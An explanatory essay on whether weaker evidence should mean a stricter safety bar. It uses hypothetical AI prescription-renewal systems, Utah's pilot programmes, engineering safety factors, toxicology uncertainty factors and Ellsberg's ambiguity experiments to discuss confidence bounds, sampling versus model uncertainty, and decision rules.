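# Sizing safety margins to the uncertainty in the evidence

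## Bars, margins and two kinds of uncertainty

Before a new product goes into use, regulators, engineers and companies have to decide how safe it must be. The safety performance they require is a bar. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. US aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Testers can't observe a product's true failure rate directly, so they estimate it by counting failures in a limited number of trials, and fewer trials give a less certain estimate. Engineers, decision theorists and statisticians disagree about whether a product with weaker evidence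 should have to meet a stricter bar.

Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew about 190 medicines for $4 each through Doctronic, an AI service that the state admitted to a trial programme, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a physician's column. Suppose two hypothetical AI systems apply to renew prescriptions, and the regulator allows at most 1 harmful error per 1,000 cases (0.1%). System A made 20 harmful errors in 40,000 test cases and System B made 1 in 2,000, so both have a measured error rate of 0.05%.

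That 0.05% is the best estimate for each system, the most reasonable value given the evidence. A safety margin is the distance a regulator requires between the best estimate and the level at which harm becomes unacceptable. Engineers often express it as a ratio called a safety factor. *Safe Design* (Hansson 2006) gives the example of a bridge with a safety factor of 2, which can bear twice the greatest load it will meet in practice. A and B both have error rates estimated at half the permitted level, so both have a factor of 2, and a regulator who required any fixed factor would have to treat them alike.

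Comparing only the best estimate with the threshold ignores how much testing lies behind the estimate. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates statistical reasoning with a system that counts as acceptable because its estimated risk score is 0.18 and the organisation's threshold is 0.25. The example doesn't state how much testing produced the 0.18. If the score were a failure rate from 100 trials, the data would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.26, which is over the threshold. With 1,000 trials, the corresponding figure would be about 0.20. Elsewhere in the paper, Lee and colleagues ask developers for confidence intervals, so the example simplifies their advice. The simplification is a natural one, and at least one real programme has a bar of this form.

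### The upper confidence bound and the rule of three

The usual way to bring the amount of testing into the decision is to compare the threshold with an upper confidence bound instead of the best estimate. To find a 95% bound, a statistician looks for the true error rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would turn up only 5% of the time. Rare, independent errors roughly follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of such events. If a system should make λ errors on average over a test, the chance of seeing none is e^−λ and the chance of seeing exactly one is λe^−λ. For B, which made one error, the equation is therefore

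e^−λ(1 + λ) = 0.05,

which gives λ ≈ 4.74. Spread over 2,000 cases, that is 0.237%. The same calculation for A, summed over every count from 0 to 20, gives λ ≈ 29.06, and over 40,000 cases 0.073%. A's bound lies under the 0.1% bar and A passes. B's lies at more than twice the bar and B fails.

The 95% describes the method, which yields a figure above the true rate in at least 95% of uses. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that B's true error rate is below 0.237%. That claim would also need a prior, meaning the probabilities people assigned to B's possible error rates before the test. The calculation does reflect how easily luck could explain each record. A system exactly on the bar would make 2 errors on average in 2,000 cases, and about 41% of the time it would make one or none, doing at least as well as B. Over 40,000 cases it would make 40 errors on average, and would do at least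 as well as A about once in 2,700 attempts.

B could not have passed even if it had made no errors. When a test finds no errors, the equation becomes e^−λ = 0.05, so λ is very nearly 3 and the upper bound is 3 divided by the number of cases. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when many were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. For B, the bound would be 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which is still over the bar. The bound falls to 0.1% only at about 3,000 error-free cases, and with one error B would need about 4,750. Meeting the aviation figure this way would take three billion failure-free flight-hours, or more than 300,000 years in the air, so nobody can show compliance by counting flights.

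Utah's prescription programme has case numbers similar to B's. Doctronic told the state that it received 2,317 renewal requests from January to September 2026 and that its AI completed fewer than 600 of them, according to Nonalgorithmic. For Legion, a second company whose AI renews psychiatric medicines, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement with physicians over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. Both bars apply only to the measured score. Legion could clear the first with 4 disagreements in 250, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to 3.7%. Even if physicians agreed with all 1,250 decisions, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.24% on the disagreement rate. Most disagreements harm nobody, so the state may have good reason to tolerate more of them than a regulator would tolerate harmful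 errors. But 1,250 cases are too few to establish a rate as low as 1 in 1,000, whether of disagreements or of harmful errors.

### False approval and false rejection

A regulator can err by approving a system that is unsafe or does not work (false approval), or by rejecting or delaying one that is safe and works (false rejection). Both errors harm patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. A renewal service could prevent only some of these deaths, but a regulator who rejects a good one loses that benefit.

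With 2,000 test cases, a regulator who looks only at the best estimate passes any system that makes 2 errors or fewer. A system with a true error rate of 0.2%, twice the permitted rate, passes about 24% of the time, while one with a true rate of 0.05% fails about 8% of the time. Under the confidence-bound rule, no system can pass on 2,000 cases, so the regulator keeps out the dangerous system but also rejects every safe one.

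More testing eases the conflict. The table shows the most errors a system can make and still pass the confidence-bound rule at the 0.1% bar, and the chance that a system with a true error rate of 0.05% will pass.

| Test cases | Most errors allowed | Measured rate at that count | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | no passing score | – | 0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 22% |
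| 5,000 | 1 | 0.02% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% | 44% |
| 40,000 | 29 | 0.07% | 98% |

The rule holds the chance of false approval at 5% or less for any system with a true rate of 0.1% or more, whatever the size of the test. The chance of false rejection varies with the size of the test, and is very high for a good system that has had few tests. Statistics alone can't justify the 5% limit or the decision to cap only one of the two error rates, because both choices depend on how bad each error is.

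### Sampling uncertainty and model uncertainty

Everything so far concerns sampling uncertainty, which comes from having few tests and shrinks as testers run more. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the tests, or the theory behind them, represent real use, and more tests of the same kind don't reduce it.

Doctronic's application to the state shows the difference. In its proposal, attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the company cited a study of 500 urgent-care video and phone consultations in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. With 4 mismatches in 500, the upper bound on the mismatch rate is about 1.8%. A study of 50,000 consultations would make the bound much tighter, but it would still apply only to urgent care. Renewals mostly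 concern chronic illness, which the state's memorandum describes as the setting where a patient's record over time matters most, because the right dose depends on how the kidneys, blood pressure or mood have changed since the last visit.

Data from real renewals remove only part of this doubt. People who choose a $4 online renewal may differ from other patients in unmeasured ways, which is one reason the memorandum concludes that the state cannot yet characterise the service's real-world safety with confidence. Using physician agreement to measure safety is also open to question. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended, and for 97%, at least one of two reviewers found the renewal appropriate given the information the AI had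 gathered. If the AI never saw a worrying blood test, a reviewer working from the same information will probably miss it too, and the case will be recorded as agreement. In a letter to Utah's medical licensing board, the American College of Physicians (2026) objected that agreement rates alone do not establish safety across real patient populations and asked for trials on representative patients.

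A small difference between test patients and real users can matter. Suppose B's true error rate is 0.05% among patients like those in its test, but 2% among patients whose health has changed since their last visit, and the test included none of these. If they make up 5% of real users, the overall rate is about 0.15% and B breaches the bar. We can't tell from either system's confidence bound whether such patients exist. A's 40,000 cases might also leave them out, and then its bound of 0.073% would hold only for patients like those tested. Hansson makes the same point about engineering, where even a failure rate that engineers know well from experience may not hold in the setting where they apply it.

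The number of test cases is therefore a poor measure of the strength of evidence unless the cases are of the same kind. If A's cases had come from simulated patients and B's from a random sample of real requests, B's short record might well be the better guide. If A and B faced cases from the same source, they share any model uncertainty that comes from that source, and B also has more sampling uncertainty because its record is shorter.

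### What "a stricter bar" can mean

People who want a stricter bar for B may want different things. Some may want a better measured score. The confidence-bound rule already requires this when there are fewer test cases. It holds every system to the same true rate of 0.1%, but a developer must show a measured rate of at most 0.02% with 5,000 cases, compared with 0.07% with 40,000. Requiring a better score addresses only sampling uncertainty, because it doesn't make the test cases more representative.

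A larger design reserve changes the system itself so that it stays further from harm than the best estimate suggests it needs to. In bridges the reserve is extra steel. In a renewal service it could be a shorter list of medicines, confined to those for which a mistaken renewal does little damage, or a setting that sends doubtful cases to a physician sooner. The drawback is that the system can be too cautious. Fierce Healthcare reports that when Doctronic's AI declined to renew and passed the case on, the physicians considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious. The company said it could adjust the system to approve more, which would reduce the reserve.

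The regulator can also leave the system as it is and require more safeguards in use. Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it has gone, and then review 5–10% each month. Only a check before the renewal goes to the pharmacy can stop an error from reaching the patient, though a later check can limit the harm and adds to the evidence. If physicians who checked in advance caught 60% of B's harmful errors, even a true rate of 0.237% would fall to about 0.095% for patients, just inside the bar. This calculation depends on knowing what share of errors physicians catch. The American College of Physicians warns of automation bias, clinicians' tendency to trust a machine's recommendations too much, which would lower that share.

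Unlike a better score, design reserve and safeguards can protect against errors that no test has revealed. Someone may therefore oppose holding B to a stricter measured score and still want physicians to review its renewals.

### Four positions

- Engineers have long used larger margins where they know less about loads, materials or ways of failing, and on this view B should have to show more safety than A because its record leaves more room for error.
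- Some decision theorists treat ambiguity, a situation in which the probabilities themselves are unknown or known only within a range, as a reason for caution in its own right, so that B's wider range counts against it even though its best estimate equals A's.
- Others would set the bar by expected costs, weighing false approval against false rejection with all the available information in the prior, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* gives their complaint about confidence bounds: a figure chosen to be conservative can backfire in later decision calculations, and it is "better to be candid than conservative".
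- Advocates of staged approval would neither pass B nor turn it away, but would permit limited use that widens as evidence accumulates.

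## The engineering case for a larger margin where evidence is weaker

People have always built extra strength into houses and tools, but numerical safety factors probably date from the later nineteenth century. Hansson traces the term to the engineer W. J. M. Rankine's *A Manual of Applied Mechanics* (1858). In the 1860s the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts under tension. Aircraft designers of the early 1920s also used a factor of roughly 2, according to *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, a history by the NASA engineers Zipay, Modlin and Larsen. The US Air Corps adopted 1.5 in 1930, at first only for loads on the tail. Engineers based that figure on the safe flying record of aircraft with an implied factor of 1.5, rather than on any single calculation, and they kept it as flight data accumulated.

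US regulations still set a general safety factor of 1.5 for airliners, whether the airframe is new or familiar. The engineering case for requiring a larger margin when a design has been tested less rests instead on what engineers expect a safety factor to protect against, and on codes that reduce the factor as evidence accumulates.

### What a safety factor covers

Hansson takes from standard accounts of structural mechanics a list of five sources of failure that safety factors are there to cover:

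- loads higher than the designer foresaw
- material with worse properties than the designer foresaw
- imperfect theory of how the structure fails
- ways of failing that nobody yet knows about
- human error, for example in the design

Engineers can often describe loads and materials with probability distributions, because they can measure wind speeds and break samples of steel. Hansson argues that they can't do the same for imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing or human error, which are mistakes in the theory or in its use. An engineer derives a failure probability from a theory of the structure, and if the theory leaves out a way of failing, so does the probability. Adding an allowance for the chance that the calculation is wrong doesn't solve the problem, because the allowance comes from another calculation that may also be wrong. The engineer could instead count how often past designs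 failed for unforeseen reasons, but that count is weak evidence about a new material or a new type of structure.

Extra strength still helps against such dangers. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 will survive an unforeseen weakness that removes a third of its strength. The less a designer knows about a structure, the more unforeseen weaknesses it may have, so the larger the reserve should be.

Zipay and colleagues reject much of this for aircraft and spacecraft. In their account, the factor covers loads beyond the design limit, the extra bending those loads cause, and parts that come out slightly thinner than the analysis assumed. It does not cover mistakes in analysis, poor design, manufacturing errors or even normal variation in material strength, which engineers handle separately when they choose the strength values for the analysis. If the factor saves an aircraft with misdrilled holes,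 they regard that as luck. The European space agencies and industry take a position somewhere in between. In ECSS's *Structural factors of safety for spaceflight hardware*, the factors cover assumed uncertainty in material properties and manufacturing, "but not a lack of engineering effort".

The reserve of strength is physically the same whatever engineers intend it for, so part of this dispute is about how to account for it. But strict accounting matters in practice, because aircraft sometimes exceed their design limits. In 1979 a Boeing 727 fell about 34,000 feet in 63 seconds over Michigan, went past the airframe's speed limit, and still landed with all 89 people alive. In 1966 a Boeing 707 broke up over Japan when it met a gust well above the design limit. An aircraft that has already lost part of its reserve to an analyst's mistake has less left for turbulence. A designer who doubts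 the analysis should therefore add a separate margin for that doubt, or check the analysis against tests.

### How scatter and small samples raise the factor

Building codes usually split the safety factor into partial safety factors, so that loads and strengths each have their own. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, give a simplified version of the rule:

S × γS ≤ R / γR

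S is the load, R is the strength, and γS and γR are partial factors of 1 or more. Engineers normally use deliberately pessimistic values for S and R, called characteristic values. The real load will exceed the characteristic load only 5% of the time, and only 5% of beams will be weaker than the characteristic strength.

A worked example shows how scatter in strength affects the factor. Suppose a beam has to carry a load that averages 100 units, with a standard deviation of 10. The beam fails if the load exceeds its strength. If load and strength both follow the normal distribution, the chance of failure depends on how many standard deviations separate the average gap between them from zero. Engineers call this number the reliability index, β:

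β = (μR − μS) / √(σR² + σS²)

Here μR and σR are the average and standard deviation of the strength, and μS and σS are those of the load. *BS EN 1990* (2005), the British edition of the European standard on the basis of structural design, sets a target β of 3.8 over 50 years for one common class of structure. That corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. Let the safety factor f be the average strength divided by the average load. If the standard deviation of the strength is 10% of its average, the target becomes

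f − 1 = 3.8 × √(0.1²f² + 0.1²),

which gives f ≈ 1.77. The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of scatter. The last column replaces the normal distribution with the lognormal, a skewed curve that rules out strengths below zero.

| Scatter in strength | Factor needed, normal distribution | Factor needed, lognormal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.47 | 1.52 |
| 10% | 1.77 | 1.71 |
| 15% | 2.44 | 1.99 |
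| 20% | 4.26 | 2.36 |

If an engineer kept the factor at 1.77 when the scatter was really 15%, the failure probability would be about 3 in 1,000 under a normal distribution, some 45 times the target. Characteristic values already account for part of the extra scatter, because beams that vary more have a lower characteristic strength, so when the scatter rises from 5% to 10%, the product of the two partial factors needs to rise only from 1.16 to 1.27.

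At 20% scatter, the choice of curve affects the result more than almost anything else in the calculation. A few dozen strength tests would rarely show which curve is right, because the two differ mainly for beams far weaker than any tested. Hansson describes the same problem with other pairs of curves and considers it a major reason engineers use safety factors even for dangers they would, in theory, prefer to handle with probabilities.

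Scatter and weak evidence are different things. Beams that vary by 20% need a large factor even if the engineer has tested thousands of them. Sampling uncertainty comes in when the engineer has to estimate the average and the scatter from a few tests, and *BS EN 1990* has a formula for this case. (A newer edition, *EN 1990-1* (2026), has since come out.) The engineer tests n beams, finds their average strength m and their scatter V, and takes as the design strength

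m × (1 − k × V),

where k comes from a table and shrinks as n grows. The aim is a strength that only about 1 beam in 1,000 would fall below. When the scatter has to come from the tests themselves, the standard tells engineers to assume at least 10%. At 10%, its values of k translate into the following factors on strength, meaning average strength divided by design strength.

| Beams tested | Factor if the scatter is unknown beforehand | Factor if the scatter is known from similar beams |
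|---|---|---|
| 1 | no value given | 1.77 |
| 4 | no factor is large enough | 1.52 |
| 5 | 4.65 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| 30 | 1.52 | 1.46 |
| Unlimited | 1.44 | 1.44 |

With four tests and unknown scatter, the formula gives a design strength below zero, while the lognormal version gives a factor of about 3.1. The rest of the table supports the engineering case. If two batches of beams have the same measured average and scatter, the batch with fewer tests needs a larger factor.

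An engineer who already knows the scatter can justify a lower factor with one test than an engineer without that knowledge can with ten. But the scatter counts as known only if the earlier tests were comparable, which the standard leaves to engineering judgement. The formula also has a multiplier, set to 1 in the table above, for all uncertainties that the tests do not cover, such as the effects of time, size or environment. The standard gives no table of values for this multiplier, so engineers who follow the formula have to judge the allowance for model uncertainty, although they calculate the one for sampling uncertainty.

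### Codes in which evidence lowers the factor

Castings, which are made by pouring molten metal into a mould, can contain hidden voids. X-rays reveal only voids above a certain size, and only if the inspector is skilled enough to see them. For sailplanes, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *CS 22.621 Casting factors* sets a factor of 2.0 for castings that have had at least one strength test and a visual inspection. A manufacturer may reduce the factor to 1.25 by testing at least three sample castings and inspecting those samples and every production casting by eye and by X-ray, or by an approved equivalent.

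The US rule for large aeroplanes treats the number of tests separately from the quality of inspection. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Casting factors* (2024), a casting is critical if its failure could prevent safe flight and landing or seriously injure someone on board. A manufacturer who inspects the whole surface of every critical casting and X-rays the important internal areas may use a factor of 1.50 after one successful strength test, or 1.25 after three. These figures multiply the general factor of 1.5, giving totals of 2.25 and 1.875. A casting tested alone must also survive a higher load than each of the three, which partly makes up for the smaller number of tests.

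These round figures look more like conventions than calculated results, but their size is reasonable. Going from one test to three lowers the casting factor by 17%. The formula in *BS EN 1990* would lower it by about 12% for the same change, for parts with a known scatter of 10%.

A manufacturer can also reduce the casting factor to 1.0 by showing that the foundry's castings vary no more than wrought metal (metal shaped by rolling or similar working). The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Casting Factors* (2014) suggests sampling at least ten separate melts, and regards a scatter in breaking strength of 3.5% or less as adequate in most cases. Tight control of the foundry reduces both the actual variation and the uncertainty about it. The official minimum has fallen over the decades, from 2.0 in an early manual to 1.25 and then to 1.0 for foundries with this degree of control.

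Spacecraft rules follow a similar pattern. The *Mechanical Specification* from Sandia, a US national laboratory, sets a safety factor of 1.50 against breaking for metal parts that will undergo qualification testing, which checks the strength of the design, and 2.00 for those that won't. For bonded joints the figures are 1.73 and 2.30. Under the European ECSS rules, engineers multiply the loads by a further "model factor", typically 1.2 for a satellite at the start of development, because their mathematical models may predict the loads badly. They can reduce it to 1.0 in steps once test measurements agree with the models, however many tests that takes.

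Bridge builders apply a similar rule to piles, the columns they drive into the ground to support a foundation. They multiply a pile's calculated strength by a resistance factor, usually below 1, so a higher factor means a smaller margin. According to the Texas Department of Transportation's *Resistance Factors*, engineers can use a higher factor if they test piles under load than if they rely only on equations for how the hammer drove the pile in.

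### Uncertainty factors in toxicology

Toxicologists cannot ethically find the harmful dose of a chemical by giving it to people, so they often start from the highest dose that produced no observed adverse effect in animals, known as the NOAEL. They divide it by a series of uncertainty factors to get a reference dose, an exposure unlikely to put people at appreciable risk. Clausen and Cantwell give the formula:

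Reference dose = NOAEL / (UA × UH × US × UD × M)

- UA allows for differences between animals and humans, and is commonly 10.
- UH allows for unusually sensitive people, such as pregnant women, and is also commonly 10.
- US allows for using a short study to judge long-term exposure, and is normally less than 10.
- UD allows for gaps in the data, such as kinds of harm that nobody has studied, and runs from 1 to 100.
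- M allows for anything else that experts think relevant, and is normally less than 10.

Suppose a 90-day rat study gives a NOAEL of 30 mg per kilogram of body weight per day. If toxicologists set UA and UH at 10, US at 3 and the others at 1, the reference dose is 30/300, or 0.1 mg per kilogram per day, which is 7 mg a day for a 70 kg adult. If a two-year study then gives the same NOAEL, US falls to 1 and the reference dose rises to 0.3 mg per kilogram, or 21 mg a day. Both studies have the same measured result, just as the two prescription systems have the same measured error rate, but the allowed exposure triples because the longer study resembles real exposure more closely.

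None of the five factors depends on the number of animals. If a dose harms none of 10 rats, the true share it would harm could still be as high as 26% (the 95% upper confidence bound). If it harms none of 50, the bound is about 6%. A small study is more likely to miss an effect and produce a higher NOAEL, which leads to a higher reference dose. Toxicology allows generously for model uncertainty, but under this formula a developer can benefit from greater sampling uncertainty.

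Some toxicologists have described the factors as shrinking when uncertainty shrinks, but Clausen and Cantwell object that better knowledge can also call for a larger factor. If new research showed that people were 25 times as sensitive to the chemical as rats, UA would have to rise from 10 to 25, and the reference dose in the 90-day example would fall from 0.1 to 0.04 mg per kilogram. UA covers both the expected difference between species and the doubt about that difference. Research reduces the doubt, but it may also show that the expected difference is larger than assumed. A regulator can therefore promise to remove the allowance for doubt once the doubt is resolved, without promising that the total factor will fall.

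### Failures from human error

Larger safety factors help most when loads or materials turn out somewhat worse than expected, but studies of real failures attribute most of them to human error. *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety* (Ren, Terwel and van Gelder, 2023) reports that many studies attribute 60–90% of structural failures to it. Love (2011) cites a 1976 study by Matousek and Schneider for the finding that gross errors can cause 80–90%. That study covered 800 failures from insurance companies' files.

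Terwel, Boot and Nelisse, in *Structural unsafety revealed by failure databases*, compared three Dutch collections totalling 741 cases. Where they could classify the error, mistakes in design, construction or use accounted for 83% of the incidents reported by a building-industry newspaper and 93% of those that went to arbitration. Faulty material accounted for 6% of the arbitration cases. The third collection consists of voluntary reports of building mistakes, so it can't show what share of failures mistakes cause. The other two are also biased, since newspapers prefer dramatic collapses and arbitrators hear only disputes. Ren and colleagues add that construction investigators tend to stop once they find an error, without asking what in the project led people to make it.

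Past success can lead builders to check too little. In 2011, the unfinished roof of an extension to the football club FC Twente's stadium in the Dutch city of Enschede collapsed, killing two people. Essential connecting bars were missing, workers had removed temporary bracing to fit safety nets, and the roof was already carrying stacked sheets and a video screen. Investigators found that the contractors' success in building an earlier extension together had led to unjustified trust and too little checking.

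How well a safety factor protects against an error depends on the size of the error. The beam with 10% scatter and a factor of 1.77 has a 7 in 100,000 chance of failure. If the load really averages 120 instead of the designer's estimate of 100, and its scatter grows in proportion, that chance rises to about 4 in 1,000. This is far above the target, but the beam will almost certainly stand. If instead the builders leave out so much steel that the beam has half its intended strength, it will fail about 80% of the time. A factor large enough to protect against that would make every correctly built beam very wasteful. Ren and colleagues note more generally that a generous margin can cover some effects of error but does not affect how often people make errors or how large the errors are.

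Safety factors can be effective even when human error causes a high share of failures. If they prevent nearly all the failures that ordinary variation would cause, errors will account for most of those that remain. Given the figures, however, making the factors even larger would probably achieve little. Suppose errors cause 90% of failures and ordinary variation 10%. Increasing the factor enough to prevent nine-tenths of the failures from variation, but none of those from error, would cut the total by only 9%. Matousek and Schneider concluded that effective checking could have prevented many of the failures they studied. *BS EN 1990* cautions that its target reliability index does not necessarily indicate how often structures actually fail, because partial factors do not account for human error.

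### Replacing factors with probabilities

The beam example is also an argument against safety factors. The same factor of 1.77 can mean 7 failures in 100,000 or 3 in 1,000, depending on the scatter, so engineers might do better to set the failure probability directly. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* contains an early proposal of this kind. It treats the safety factor as a ratio of two varying quantities, strength and load, so any single value is only one point in a distribution. On this view, the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety and should replace the factor.

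Probabilistic design also treats weak evidence more strictly. An engineer with few tests has to allow for a wider range of possible strengths, which raises the calculated probability of failure, so the beam has to be stronger to meet the target. The factors by number of tests in *BS EN 1990* come from a calculation of this kind, with a prior that assumes almost nothing about the beams. Both methods therefore lead to a larger margin for sampling uncertainty, but they differ on model uncertainty and human error. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, holds that a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior and updates it with data, should in principle handle every kind of uncertainty. In practice, engineers also rely on other methods, such as quality assurance and robust design.

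Doorn and Hansson's *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (2011) treats probabilistic design and safety factors as complementary. Probabilistic analysis helps engineers set priorities and judge how effective a safety measure is. But most applications involve too much uncertainty for it to give an objective probability of failure, and engineers still need safety factors for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability.

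Hansson had earlier illustrated the danger of relying on the calculation alone. Suppose a shipbuilder convincingly calculates that a new ship is almost unsinkable and that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer would install the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. A defender of probabilities could reply that the analyst should have included the chance of being wrong. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is badly mistaken would probably outweigh the tiny calculated risk of sinking, and the lifeboats may then be worth their cost. But the 1 in 1,000 would be a guess, so the two sides would be disagreeing about whether to act on an explicit guess or a customary precaution.

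The advantage of an explicit guess is that other people can see it and dispute it. A safety factor combines what engineers know with how much they care about the harm. Some partial factors, for example, depend on how many people will be in or near the structure. Someone who sees only the final number can't tell whether it is high because the evidence is poor or because the harm would be serious.

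Doorn and Hansson's argument also leaves the size of the factor open. If nobody can assign a probability to a danger, engineers cannot calculate how much safer a factor of 2 is than a factor of 1.5. Clausen and Cantwell accept that engineers and toxicologists have chosen their factors partly because they seem to work, and that this impression may rest on little information. Aircraft designers could settle on 1.5 because many aircraft had already flown safely with it. A new kind of product has no such history, so there is a much stronger argument for adding some extra margin than for choosing any particular number.

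Space agencies have mostly kept factors of safety. NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2014) allows projects to use probabilistic criteria only with case-by-case approval.

### When a larger factor cannot replace a test

NASA generally requires engineers to verify a structure both by analysis and by a strength test. A project may ask to rely on analysis alone only if the structure is metal, and it then generally has to use larger safety factors than it would for tested hardware. It also has to give an acceptable engineering reason for trusting the analysis.

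The standard gives examples of such reasons. The design may be simple, with easily traced forces and loads the engineers know with high confidence. It may closely resemble an earlier structure that passed its tests and behaved as the analysis predicted, provided the manufacturer has kept the same control over production. Or the engineers may have tested the parts that are hardest to analyse and found that the results matched their model. All of these reduce model uncertainty, whereas a larger factor only adds strength to a design the engineers may have misunderstood. A strength test can also expose a wrong calculation or a badly made part that no one suspected.

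NASA does not allow composite and bonded structures to rely on analysis alone. For safety-critical parts, it sets a design factor of 2.0 near joints and changes of thickness, where stresses can be hard to calculate, compared with 1.4 or 1.5 for uniform material. Even with the higher factor, every article that will fly must pass a proof test, unless the project meets the standard's separate requirements for an alternative approach.

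## The decision-theory case for caution when probabilities are unknown

Engineers add margins for what they don't know largely because experience has taught them to. Decision theorists ask whether a reasonable person, choosing between two options with equal best estimates of risk, may prefer the one whose probabilities are better known. If so, a regulator could count one option's short record against it without claiming that it is probably more dangerous than the other.

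### Ellsberg's urns

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described two urns that each hold 100 balls, each ball red or black. In one urn, exactly 50 are red. In the other, the number of red balls could be anything from 0 to 100. A player bets on a colour and wins $100 if a ball drawn at random from the urn is that colour. Most of the people Ellsberg asked didn't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they preferred the urn with 50 of each.

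No single probability can explain this. Someone who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think red has less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, and by the same reasoning must think the same of black. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances have to add up to 100%.

Ellsberg then supposed that the player had already drawn two or four balls from the unknown urn, half of them red. People still preferred the known urn, though a little less strongly. This resembles the choice between A and B, because the best estimate is 50% for both urns but the player knows much more about one of them.

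In a second version, a single urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Ellsberg asked people to choose between bets I and II, and then between III and IV.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People most often chose I over II and IV over III. Choosing I implies that red is more likely than black, while choosing IV implies the reverse. The two questions differ only in that yellow pays nothing in the first and $100 in the second, whichever bet the player picks. Under the statistician L. J. Savage's sure-thing principle, a payment that both options share should not affect the choice between them, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV.

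The principle is one of the axioms from which Savage derived the standard theory of rational choice. In that theory, people act as if they had a definite probability for every event and chose the option with the highest expected utility, the average value of its outcomes weighted by probability. When Ellsberg put his problems to prominent economists and statisticians, some obeyed the axioms, but others violated them and kept to their choices even after thinking about the conflict. Savage was in the second group when Ellsberg last tested him.

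Ellsberg called the difference between the urns ambiguity. It depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information people have, and on whether the sources agree. A large sample can still leave much ambiguity if people doubt its relevance, so ambiguity includes model uncertainty as well as sampling uncertainty.

### Judging each option by its worst expected value

The best-known rule for such situations comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. Someone who knows too little to settle on one probability considers a set of them, works out the expected utility of each option under every member of the set, and judges the option by the lowest figure:

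V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], over all P in C

Here f is the option, u measures how good each outcome is, C is the set of probabilities, and E_P is the average under one P in C. In the three-colour game, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to two-thirds. If we value outcomes in dollars, bet I is worth $33 whatever the urn contains, and bet II is worth $0 at worst. Bet III is worth $33 at worst, and bet IV is always worth $67. Under the rule, we therefore choose bets I and IV, as most people did.

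Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on people's choices. One condition, uncertainty aversion, concerns hedging. Suppose a player is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black in the unknown two-colour urn. Tossing a coin to pick the colour gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the player should like the coin toss at least as much as either bet. Another condition, a weaker version of a standard axiom, is that if a player prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same guaranteed payoff must not reverse the preference. Mixing them with an uncertain payoff may reverse it, because that payoff might act as a hedge. Anyone whose choices meet these conditions, and a few less controversial ones, chooses as if by the worst-case rule with some set of probabilities. The theorem doesn't determine which set the evidence supports.

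To apply the rule to the two prescription systems, suppose that a case handled correctly is worth 1 and a harmful error costs 1,000. With an error rate of p, the average value of a case is

(1 − p) − 1,000p = 1 − 1,001p,

which is zero when p is about 0.1%, the regulator's bar. Refusing a system counts as 0. At the best estimate of 0.05%, each system is worth about +0.50 per case. For the set of probabilities, we can take the error rates between a lower and an upper 95% confidence bound, which run from 0.033% to 0.073% for A and from 0.003% to 0.237% for B. A is then worth between +0.27 and +0.67, and B between −1.37 and +0.97. The worst-case rule admits A at +0.27 and rejects B at −1.37.

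The value of a case always falls as the error rate rises, so only the upper end of each range affects the decision. The worst-case rule therefore agrees with the practice of comparing the upper confidence bound with the bar, and it provides a reason for that practice that statistics alone couldn't. The rule also ignores the possibility that B's error rate is less than a tenth of A's.

Ellsberg had proposed a less extreme rule. A person takes a weighted average of the best estimate and the worst case, where the weight on the best estimate, ρ, reflects confidence in it:

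ρ × (value at the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst value)

B passes under this rule if ρ is above about 0.73, and A passes at any ρ. Ellsberg imagined a follower of Savage complaining that the best estimate already includes the bad possibilities, so bringing in the worst case counts them twice. In his imagined exchange, the cautious person replies that they have little faith in the estimate. They would rely on it when betting pennies, but when the stakes are important they also want to know how much they might reasonably expect to lose. Ellsberg describes such people as acting as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate, not as believing that the worst will happen.

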